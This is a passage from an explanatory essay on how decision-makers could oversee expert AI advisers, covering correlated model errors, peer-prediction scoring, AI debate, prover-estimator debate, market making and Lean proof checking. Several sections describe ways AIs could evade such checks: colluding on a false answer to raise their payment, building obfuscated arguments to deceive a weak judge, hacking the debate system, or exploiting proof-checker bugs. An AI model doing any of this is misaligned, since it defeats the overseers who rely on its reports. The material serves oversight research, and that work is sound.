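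Some of these shared errors may be faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, in a set of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer, and on six more, 36 did. The paper concludes that the models agreed because the test was flawed. On questions beyond human knowledge, it will be hard to tell whether 37 AIs that disagree with every human expert have made the same mistake or discovered something true.

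### What a panel of AIs is worth

If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of extra models could bring the total above 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79.

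All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If they had erred independently, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to correlation. People disagree about many of the questions, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the annotators didn't share.

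Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. The table shows three of their panels. The last column comes from a second dataset, on which the leading models did much worse.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes | Accuracy of majority vote | Same, second dataset |
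|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Six leading and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

The three leading models come from three companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Buying from different companies seems to help very little, because leading models from different providers were about as correlated as several models from Google. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small ones. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote on both datasets, from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent on the first and from 67.3 to 71.3 per cent on the second. But a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok did better still on the first dataset, so a city can't assume that a more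 varied panel is always better.

A majority vote can also be wrong when some of the models are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Someone who consulted all 15 would nearly always hear the right answer but would often have no reason to choose it.

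Researchers can measure these correlations only on questions with known answers. The city's advisers might share fewer errors about the great storm than about Colombian law, or they might share more, because they would all have to reason from the same few records of extreme floods. Their disagreement about barriers and embankments is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't protect against an error in what they agree on, such as how far the sea will rise.

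### Checking two advisers against each other

Two advisers who share a bias may still have to tell the truth if the decision-maker can compare their reports. Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, model two experts who share a goal that differs from the decision-maker's. Each expert chooses a test to run, sees the result in private and reports to the decision-maker. If both ran the same test and their reports differ, one of them must be lying.

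The decision-maker can't tell which expert lied or what the true result was, so any punishment has to hurt both experts whatever the result. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a punishment exists if the experts chose the test that suits them best. In their numerical example, the decision-maker starts out giving one of two possibilities a 45 per cent chance of being true. The experts choose a test that moves this estimate to either 30 or 60 per cent, and they report the result honestly. If their reports conflict, the decision-maker takes a compromise action that both experts like less than the one they would have got by being honest.

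On the estuary, this could mean that both advisers want a large project and the council builds a small one whenever their survey results conflict. The advisers would then report their results honestly, but they would have chosen surveys that suit them. In the example, the experts avoid a test that would settle the question because it would give them a reason to lie about the result.

The method also does not protect against two advisers telling the same lie, because the proof shows only that neither gains by lying alone. The method depends on both advisers having seen the same evidence, since honest advisers can report different findings if they investigate independently. A city should therefore give its advisers the same data if it wants to detect lies, but different data if it wants their errors to cancel. It could do some of each by having both advisers analyse the same soil samples and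 then search different archives.

### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Peer prediction pays an adviser according to how well its answer predicts another adviser's answer, so the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. Bergemann and colleagues' scoring of two ground inspections is a related method.

Suppose two AIs separately review many embankment designs and report each one as safe or unsafe. If one AI finds a design unsafe, there is an 80 per cent chance that the other does too. If it finds the design safe, there is a 30 per cent chance that the other finds it unsafe. The city treats a report of "unsafe" as an 80 per cent forecast that the other AI will say "unsafe", and a report of "safe" as a 30 per cent forecast. It pays the reporting AI 1 minus the forecast's squared error. If the other AI is honest, an AI that finds a design unsafe earns 0.84 on average for saying so and 0.59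 for lying, while one that finds it safe earns 0.79 for saying so and 0.54 for lying. Each AI therefore earns more by telling the truth, as long as the other does too.

But they can do better still by agreeing on an answer in advance.

| What both AIs do | Average payment to each |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.82 |
| Always say "safe" | 0.91 |
| Always say "unsafe" | 0.96 |

Once both advisers always say "safe", neither gains by changing its answer alone, because it would no longer match the other's. If a developer wants to sell embankments, the false answer that earns the advisers a higher reward than the truth also suits the developer.

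The city can remove the reward for giving the same answer every time by paying the AIs for how often they agree about the same design, minus how often their answers match on different designs. Honest AIs agree on the same design 76 per cent of the time and match on different ones 52 per cent of the time, so they earn 0.24. AIs that always say "safe" match 100 per cent of the time on both and earn nothing. But suppose a favoured contractor is bidding on half of the designs, and both AIs call a design safe exactly when that contractor is bidding. They always agree on the same design and match on different ones 50 per cent of the time, so they earn 0.5, about twice as much as honest AIs.

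The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, adds a second question. Each adviser gives its own answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. It earns more if its answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and more again for accurate predictions. The first part of the score is

ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share).

Suppose 100 AIs say whether a hidden layer of silt would weaken the embankments. Thirty say yes, but on average the AIs predicted that 15 would. Each yes scores ln(0.30/0.15), about 0.69, and each no scores ln(0.70/0.85), about −0.19. The reasoning is that an AI with evidence of silt will expect other AIs to have found it too, while AIs without the evidence will underestimate how many have. The serum can therefore reward a well-informed minority that a majority vote would overrule.

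It would pay the same 0.69 to thirty copies of one model that had all misread the same survey, or to thirty AIs that had agreed to invent the silt. Peer prediction and the serum both reward what advisers have in common, whether that is knowledge, a shared error or a secret agreement. The results on Colombian law suggest that, in a scheme that pays for matching, a model that knew the right answer when most of the others were wrong would usually earn more by giving the popular wrong answer.

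Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, consider these methods effective for single questions but see a further problem with complex ones. Suppose an old embankment failed from one of three equally likely causes. One expert has ruled out the second cause and another has ruled out the third. Each gives the first cause a probability of 1/2, although their combined evidence makes it certain. If they exchange only their probabilities, each may wrongly assume that the other has ruled out the same cause, and both may stay at 1/2. To learn the truth, they have to exchange their evidence.

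Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money betting market with a chat where traders can explain their bets. When trading ends, a random draw decides whether the bets on a hypothesis pay out, with a probability equal to the final price, so nobody has to find out whether the hypothesis is true. A trader with good evidence can buy at a low price, post the evidence and profit when it persuades the others. Osipov and Osipov show that the traders can reach an equilibrium in which they share what they know and bet as if the truth would decide the outcome.

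However, a bet on a false hypothesis also usually pays if most traders believe it. The chat guards against this when traders can judge one another's evidence, as scientists often can. But the two advisers on the estuary can justify their forecasts only by pointing to millions of cases that no engineer could read. Other AIs might be able to judge such evidence, but the council would then also be relying on those AIs to be independent.

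## Can a weaker judge settle a dispute between stronger experts?

The council could also have the two AIs argue in front of it and act as the judge, the person or weaker AI that decides which of two stronger AIs to believe. Juries do something similar when two engineers give conflicting testimony about why a bridge collapsed. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges supervise stronger AIs, often with help from other AIs.

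### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs by having them argue with each other. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, attacking the weakest step in each other's case. A human picks the AI that said the most useful true things as the winner, and the other loses. After training, an AI can answer questions without a debate.

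The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an AI facing a capable opponent does best by being honest. Irving and colleagues present the claim as something to test, and expect that whether it holds will depend on the judge and the subject.

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. "AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the price of hotels. If either AI had a better argument, it would have used it, so a single exchange between strong opponents is evidence that the arguments they left out were no better. Similarly, an amateur can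 tell which of two Go masters is stronger by counting the score of a game, without understanding the moves.

The rules also discourage collusion, since two AIs that care only about winning debates gain nothing by cooperating. But Irving and colleagues mention that a capable AI might hack the system that runs the debates so that both sides always win.

### From a thousand houses to one

Suppose the advisers disagree about how many of the 1,024 houses along the estuary stand less than three metres above sea level. The first says 420 and the second says 419. The council can't survey them all, so it asks the first adviser to divide its count between the north bank and the south bank, which have 512 houses each. The second adviser says which of the two counts is wrong. The first then divides that count in the same way, and they continue until one house is left.

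| Houses in dispute | First adviser's count | Second adviser's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 420 | 419 |
| 512 | 208 | 207 |
| 256 | 95 | 94 |
| 128 | 51 | 50 |
| … | … | … |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

At each stage, the council only checks that the first adviser's two numbers add up to the previous one. After ten divisions, an engineer measures one doorstep, and the council learns which adviser was wrong. If the first adviser's count had been right, the second would have had no false half to challenge, and the measurement would have proved the second wrong. Settling a dispute over about a million houses would take only 20 divisions.

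Irving and colleagues use this method to count prime numbers and to check long simulations. If two AIs disagree about the result of a million-step flood model, one states the model's state halfway through, and the other says which half contains the error. They repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step, which an engineer can work out by hand.

Checking a single step fails if the simulation involves chance. Suppose that each hour a storm has a 30 per cent chance of taking a turn that spares the city. An adviser selling embankments could show the council a storm that takes the lucky turn twelve hours in a row. A judge who checks any one step will find it plausible, but all twelve together happen in only about one in two million storms. The other adviser could object that the whole path is too lucky, but Irving and colleagues doubted that an honest AI could always find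 a flaw like this, and left the problem open.

### What the mathematics promises

Debate is related to interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. In debate, the checker hears from two provers who argue for opposite verdicts. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) traces this arrangement to a 1997 paper by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian.

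To see how much a second prover helps, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. By itself, *H* can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI supplies a solution *x* for *H* to check, the class grows to NP, which covers puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If a second AI can reply with an objection *y*, the first AI wins when

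there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts.

Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

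The judge needs to read only part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of places a judge must check grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so squaring the size roughly doubles that number.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies. Human judges tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a council that wants a barrier may reject a sound final step. AIs are also already more persuasive than champion debaters.

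Judges can sometimes check reasoning about things they do not understand. A councillor who has never heard of "piping failure" can still see that if every piping failure starts at the foot of the bank, then any particular one must have started there. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a proof in a branch of mathematics the judge does not know. But they note that human reasoning often uses complicated concepts in ways that nobody can reduce to formal steps.

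The debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues observe that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin. The council has the same problem, because nobody can show it the great storm before it votes.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In the dispute about the houses, the second adviser knew which half of the count was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a debater knows that an argument is wrong but not where the error is.

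Suppose an AI claims that a number with 600 digits is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both AIs can use a fast test to learn that the claim is false, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest AI divides all the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false. The honest AI has to challenge one of them and can only guess, so nine times out of ten it picks a true claim and loses. If it guesses correctly, the dishonest AI divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the honest AI has to guess again. Its chance of guessing correctly three rounds in a row is one in a thousand.

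This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Breaking an argument into pieces normally exposes a lie, but a dishonest debater can choose pieces that neither side can evaluate. Here the judge could run the fast test too, but on other questions the honest AI may have no evidence beyond its conviction that the argument fails somewhere. An adviser might defend the embankments with a calculation covering 2,000 layers of soil, one of which it has made too strong. Its rival could know from experience that the total is implausible but be unable to say which layer is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments, reported by Beth Barnes in 2020, in which such arguments emerged without debaters planning them.

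*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the entire argument in a form that humans could judge. An honest debater can then win without much computing power. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the debaters only have to work out the part in dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this requirement to making a programmer document every line so thoroughly that the documentation answers any criticism a reviewer might make.

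### Letting the critic be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two AIs different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each claim a probability. The prover then picks a claim, labels the estimator's probability too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. At the end, a human checks a claim small enough to judge.

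Let *p* be the estimator's probability for a claim, and let *v* be 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Apart from a scaling factor, the prover earns

*v* − *p* if it said "too low", and *p* − *v* if it said "too high".

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. Before the last round, no human has checked anything, so *v* comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the smaller claims. The prover can therefore profit if those probabilities are inconsistent with the estimator's earlier ones.

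In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so it gains nothing on average. The estimator can maintain that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that the whole argument therefore fails, but it no longer has to say which one.

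An honest prover can still win when a stubborn estimator gives a true claim only a 50 per cent chance. The prover says "too low", pursues the claim until a human confirms it, and collects the difference. The stakes rise every round, so the gain from a late confirmation outweighs any earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can beat any estimator. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average while using not much more computing power than the prover. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of a suitable argument.

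A suitable argument has a conclusion that isn't too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims behind it. Suppose the answer to each smaller claim is wrong with a probability of at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with a probability of at most *ρε*, however the errors are related. For instance, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. A chain of ten claims that must all be true has a *ρ* of 10. If exactly one claim is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, each has only a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong.

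Delicate arguments take a lot of computing to judge. With *d* levels of smaller claims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1). For three levels, that is 1/256 when *ρ* is 4 and 1/10,000 when *ρ* is 10. The estimator must be accurate enough to detect such a small reward, and the bound on its computing grows with the square of that accuracy. An argument with a *ρ* of 10 could therefore take about 1,500 times as much computing as one with a *ρ* of 4. The bound also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims at each step, which is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

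The method rejects unstable arguments even if they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safe way to fail. That is reasonable when the judge can decline to act, but a council that rejects both advisers' arguments still has to decide how to protect the city.

### Claims with no last step

All these methods narrow a dispute to something a human can check. This works for some of the flood advisers' claims. If one adviser says that 41 of 300 similar embankments have failed, the dispute narrows to one embankment, which an engineer can look up in an archive.

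The claim that those 300 embankments are similar to the city's is much harder to narrow. The adviser learned which similarities matter from millions of cases, and it may be unable to express that knowledge as a rule. A debate might trace the judgement back to a number inside the model. An engineer could confirm that the model multiplied by that number correctly, but couldn't tell whether it was the right number.

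Experience also tends to consist of many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose each of 1,000 past floods raises the odds that the embankments will fail by 1 per cent. Together they multiply the odds by about 21,000, yet the rival adviser can truthfully say of any one flood that it provides almost no evidence. But if ten storms caused all 1,000 floods, and each storm's later floods add no evidence beyond its first, the odds should rise by only about 10 per cent. The council can't work out which calculation is right by examining a single flood.

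Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty in 2018. They thought one debater could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they expected this to work reliably only when the pieces of evidence combine in a simple way, such as by addition. In their paper on automated alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, go further and argue that existing oversight methods, such as debate, have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may share the same errors.

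Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one AI reveals about another. Breaking up such a task leaves smaller judgements, some of which will also be fuzzy. This still helps if each is easier than the original, but they consider it an open question whether that is true of the research they have in mind. They also warn that AIs' solutions may rely on heuristics learned from vast amounts of data that humans can't follow.

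Human experts have been wrong about fuzzy questions for decades at a time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Experiments eventually forced physicists to abandon the idea, but a council voting on a flood defence can't wait for later evidence to correct its judges.

AI research also contains mistakes that no human would think to look for. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI designs a test for scheming and saves it in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model taking the test. A rival AI might notice the problem with the file name, and a human can understand the objection immediately. Debate works best on mistakes like this one, which are hard to find but easy to recognise once pointed out.

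### Giving the judge a handbook

In 2020, Paul Christiano proposed "learning the prior", also called imitative generalisation, as a way to make an AI's experience usable by people. Ordinary training finds a model that fits known cases and then relies on it for new ones. In Christiano's scheme, an AI searches for a text *Z* that would help people predict the known cases themselves. For the city, *Z* would be a handbook about rivers.

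People judge how plausible the handbook is, and how probable it makes each known outcome. The AI looks for the handbook with the highest value of

log *P*(*Z*) + [log *P*(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *Z*) + … + log *P*(*y_n* | *x_n*, *Z*)],

where *x_i* describes a past embankment and *y_i* records whether it failed. Engineers then use the winning handbook to assess new embankments. Another model learns to imitate their answers, so that they don't have to answer every question in person.

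Suppose that, according to one handbook, embankments fail when there is peat under the clay. The engineers give this explanation a prior probability of 1 in 100, and it assigns a probability of 0.90 to each of 100 known outcomes. A second handbook relies on an odd coincidence of dates. The engineers give it a prior of one in a million, but it fits slightly better, assigning 0.92 to each outcome. Ordinary training might choose the second. When the engineers' priors are included, the first scores about 1,100 times higher. The difference could matter a lot in the great storm, because a pattern that held in every past flood may not hold in that one.

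The scheme is hard to carry out because the handbook has to contain everything useful that the AI learned. If the AI learned from millions of rivers, the handbook could be far too long for anyone to read. People would then need other AIs to help them judge whether it was plausible and work out what it implied. If those AIs did this by debating, the problems of debate would return. And if some of the AI's knowledge can't be put into words, engineers with a handbook will predict floods less well than the AI does alone, so a city that insisted on the handbook would gain safety but get worse forecasts.

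Bowkis and colleagues make a more modest proposal for AI research. One AI would condense a large body of work into a few new studies, and another would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone. Humans would have far less to check. But scoring the predictions measures only how well the new studies preserve the original conclusions, so a mistake made throughout the original work could survive.

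### Predicting what the judge will conclude

In 2020, Evan Hubinger proposed AI market making as another alternative to debate. One AI predicts what a human will believe after hearing all the arguments. A second AI supplies whichever argument would change that prediction most. The prediction works like a market price, and the second AI works like a trader who profits by moving it.

Suppose the first AI predicts that the council will end up giving the embankments a 60 per cent chance of surviving the great storm. The second AI points out that the clay is sinking, and the prediction drops to 35 per cent. The largest change it can make now is to mention the drains that slow the sinking, which brings the prediction back to 50 per cent. The same AI therefore has a reason to argue both sides, and it stops when nothing it could add would change the prediction much.

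But the final figure is a forecast of the council's opinion, so if the council can't tell good evidence from bad, the process will settle on whatever the council would find convincing.

In November 2025, *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues) tested a simplified version without humans. A language model gave a probability and its reasons, then a copy of the same model wrote an argument designed to shift that probability as far as possible. The two copies repeated this until the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of one another or the first copy had given ten judgements. The test covered 16 models and five sets of questions with known answers. The table shows how many percentage points each model family's average accuracy rose above that of its first answers.

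| Questions | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 2.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| General knowledge and common sense | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Moral common sense | 1.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Justice | −1.0 | 10.0 | −0.9 |

Most models improved, but accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8 per cent more accurate than debate, although debate sometimes improved accuracy more from the starting point. Some of the improvement may have come from letting the models think again, since the comparison was with their first answers.

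The test provides little evidence about a city and its advisers, because the AI making the arguments was no more capable than the AI judging them. Gho and colleagues also assumed both AIs were acting in good faith, and they used questions with two possible answers.

### How weak judges have done

The original debate experiment used a judge that knew less than the debaters. Irving and colleagues had two AIs argue about which handwritten digit a picture showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few of the picture's pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

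Much of this depended on making the liar name a false digit in advance. When the liar could change its story during the debate, the judge's accuracy with six pixels was only 74.4 per cent. A council should therefore make each adviser commit to a definite forecast before the argument begins. The experiment also favoured the honest debater because neither side could lie about the colour of a pixel.

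Later experiments used language, and in most of them language models played both the debaters and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention three from 2023 and 2024, and say that research in this area shows some positive signs that debate makes judges more accurate on standard sets of questions. To imitate a capability gap, experimenters can give the debaters information that the judge doesn't have, as Irving and colleagues had suggested. This is a good model of an adviser who has read the city's soil survey when the council hasn't, but a weaker model of one whose knowledge the council couldn't absorb however long it read.

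Oversight also tends to fail more often as the capability gap grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats oversight as a contest between unequal players and gives them Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *D* points below its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

The weaker side's chance of winning is 24 per cent for a gap of 200 points, 9 per cent for 400 and 1 per cent for 800. If it is easier to refute a lie than to tell one, the supervisor has an advantage. If that advantage is worth 400 points, the supervisor has an even chance against an AI rated 400 points higher.

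A weaker judge can sometimes do better by using an AI of intermediate strength. Suppose the judge checks an AI 200 points above itself, and that AI checks the strongest one, another 200 points up. Each check succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and if failures are independent, both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each check succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 per cent of the time because there are more checks that can fail.

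Choosing between two plans that nobody can test is especially hard for today's AIs. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, matching the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and almost none did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

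The researchers didn't find the task easy either. They scored the proposals alone, discussed them in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Afterwards, those who felt strongly confident agreed with the other pair 68 per cent of the time. The 77 per cent figure is for the final test, which included only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimated it by taking one random score for each proposal from the other pair of researchers and comparing the two scores. A more common measure gave 83 per cent but could cover only 50 of the 92 pairs of proposals.

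In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to one another but the models could not. The reply was that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The reader also wondered whether a debate between several AIs would close much of the gap. Trying this would be a useful test of debate on questions without a known answer.

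AI judgement looks much better when results can show who was right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), 20 models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments, so only the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing, although the estimate is uncertain enough that its true advantage could be small.

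The two tests measure different skills, so the contrast may not be entirely due to whether anyone can check the results. *TASTE* also scores an AI by its agreement with human experts. An AI that judged research better than the experts would lose marks for disagreeing with them, and its score would not show that it was right.

To avoid this problem, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight on questions that are easy for an expert but hard for the judge, or on finished research that the AIs have never seen. The city could run such a trial on an embankment collapse that engineers have already explained. Two AIs would argue about the cause in front of councillors who didn't know the explanation. If the councillors usually picked the right side, that would be good evidence that debate can help them judge as well as their own engineers. The trial could not include claims that the engineers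 themselves are unable to judge.

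## Checks that do not depend on trusting the speaker

Some claims need no judge because they come with evidence that anyone can test without trusting the AI that made them. For example, someone can prove that 8,051 is not prime by showing that it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can check the multiplication, no matter who supplied the factors or how they found them. In October 2026, AIs made two much bigger claims of this kind.

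### A proof that nobody had understood

On 6 October, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every item needs a label and every rule links two items, so that the label of one determines the label of the other. If some labelling obeys all the rules, a computer can find it quickly. But according to the conjecture, no fast method can reliably tell a puzzle whose best labelling breaks a few rules from one where every labelling breaks nearly all of them, unless fast methods exist for every problem in NP.

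A day later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. It used earlier results without explaining why they applied and relied on a bizarre new construction. Mathematicians would normally have little reason to believe such a paper, but OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

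A Lean file contains the statement of a theorem and its proof, both written as code. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small program called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to check that the proof has no gaps. The check does not depend on why anyone chose a step, so bad writing and bad motives do not affect it, and neither does length if the computer is big enough. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

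The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 somebody published an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous conjecture that got past two separately written checkers. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a different bug in each, and that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the longer-term response, which lets users run five kernels on the same proof. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these kernels and a proof that the kernel never accepts a contradiction, provided that standard set theory contains none. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used this kernel on the Riemann proof. Breitner, who supervised the work, has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

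### What people still have to confirm

The kernel confirms that the code proves the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper's title. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so the statement becomes false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would cover no cases and the proof would be trivial.

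Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that a reader of OpenAI's August 2026 release had to compare twelve formal statements instead of studying 249 pages. But some statements are very long. The company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false.

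People also have to check which theorem the code proves. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the conjecture. Still, the code seems to be a good sign. OpenAI has withdrawn three of its 722 papers, and thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof.

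Experts can disagree about whether a correct proof answers the original question. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes OpenAI's result on Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Five physicists confirmed that the Lean code corresponded to the existence part of a famous prize problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page explanation. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objected that the official problem description requires this kind of existence proof to establish further properties too. His objection concerns the meaning of a few paragraphs, which physicists are well able to debate, and not the logic of the proof.

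Lean and other proof checkers also don't check whether a result is new, so they would accept a correct solution that had already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

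### Where the seeds came from

The other October case concerns elliptic curves, which protect many secure internet connections. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST adopted several curves supplied by the National Security Agency (NSA). Each came with a 160-bit number called a seed. Anyone can run the seed through a scrambling function called a hash and derive part of the curve's equation from the result, which shows that the NSA did not choose that part directly. But the NSA never explained where the seeds came from. In theory, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

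For years, the best explanation for the ECDSA curve seeds was Jerry Solinas's memory. Solinas, a longtime NSA employee quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), believed that the seeds came from a joke phrase about giving two colleagues a raise. He could not remember the exact words, so nobody could test the story.

An internal Claude model found a different answer in less than half an hour, without hints. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s and wrote a program to compare 34 possibilities with the published seeds. Several seeds had zeros where one generator always puts them, which had a one in 5,810 chance of happening by accident. Claude then reconstructed that generator's internal state and ran the generator backwards to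 its starting value, which was the time on a computer's clock.

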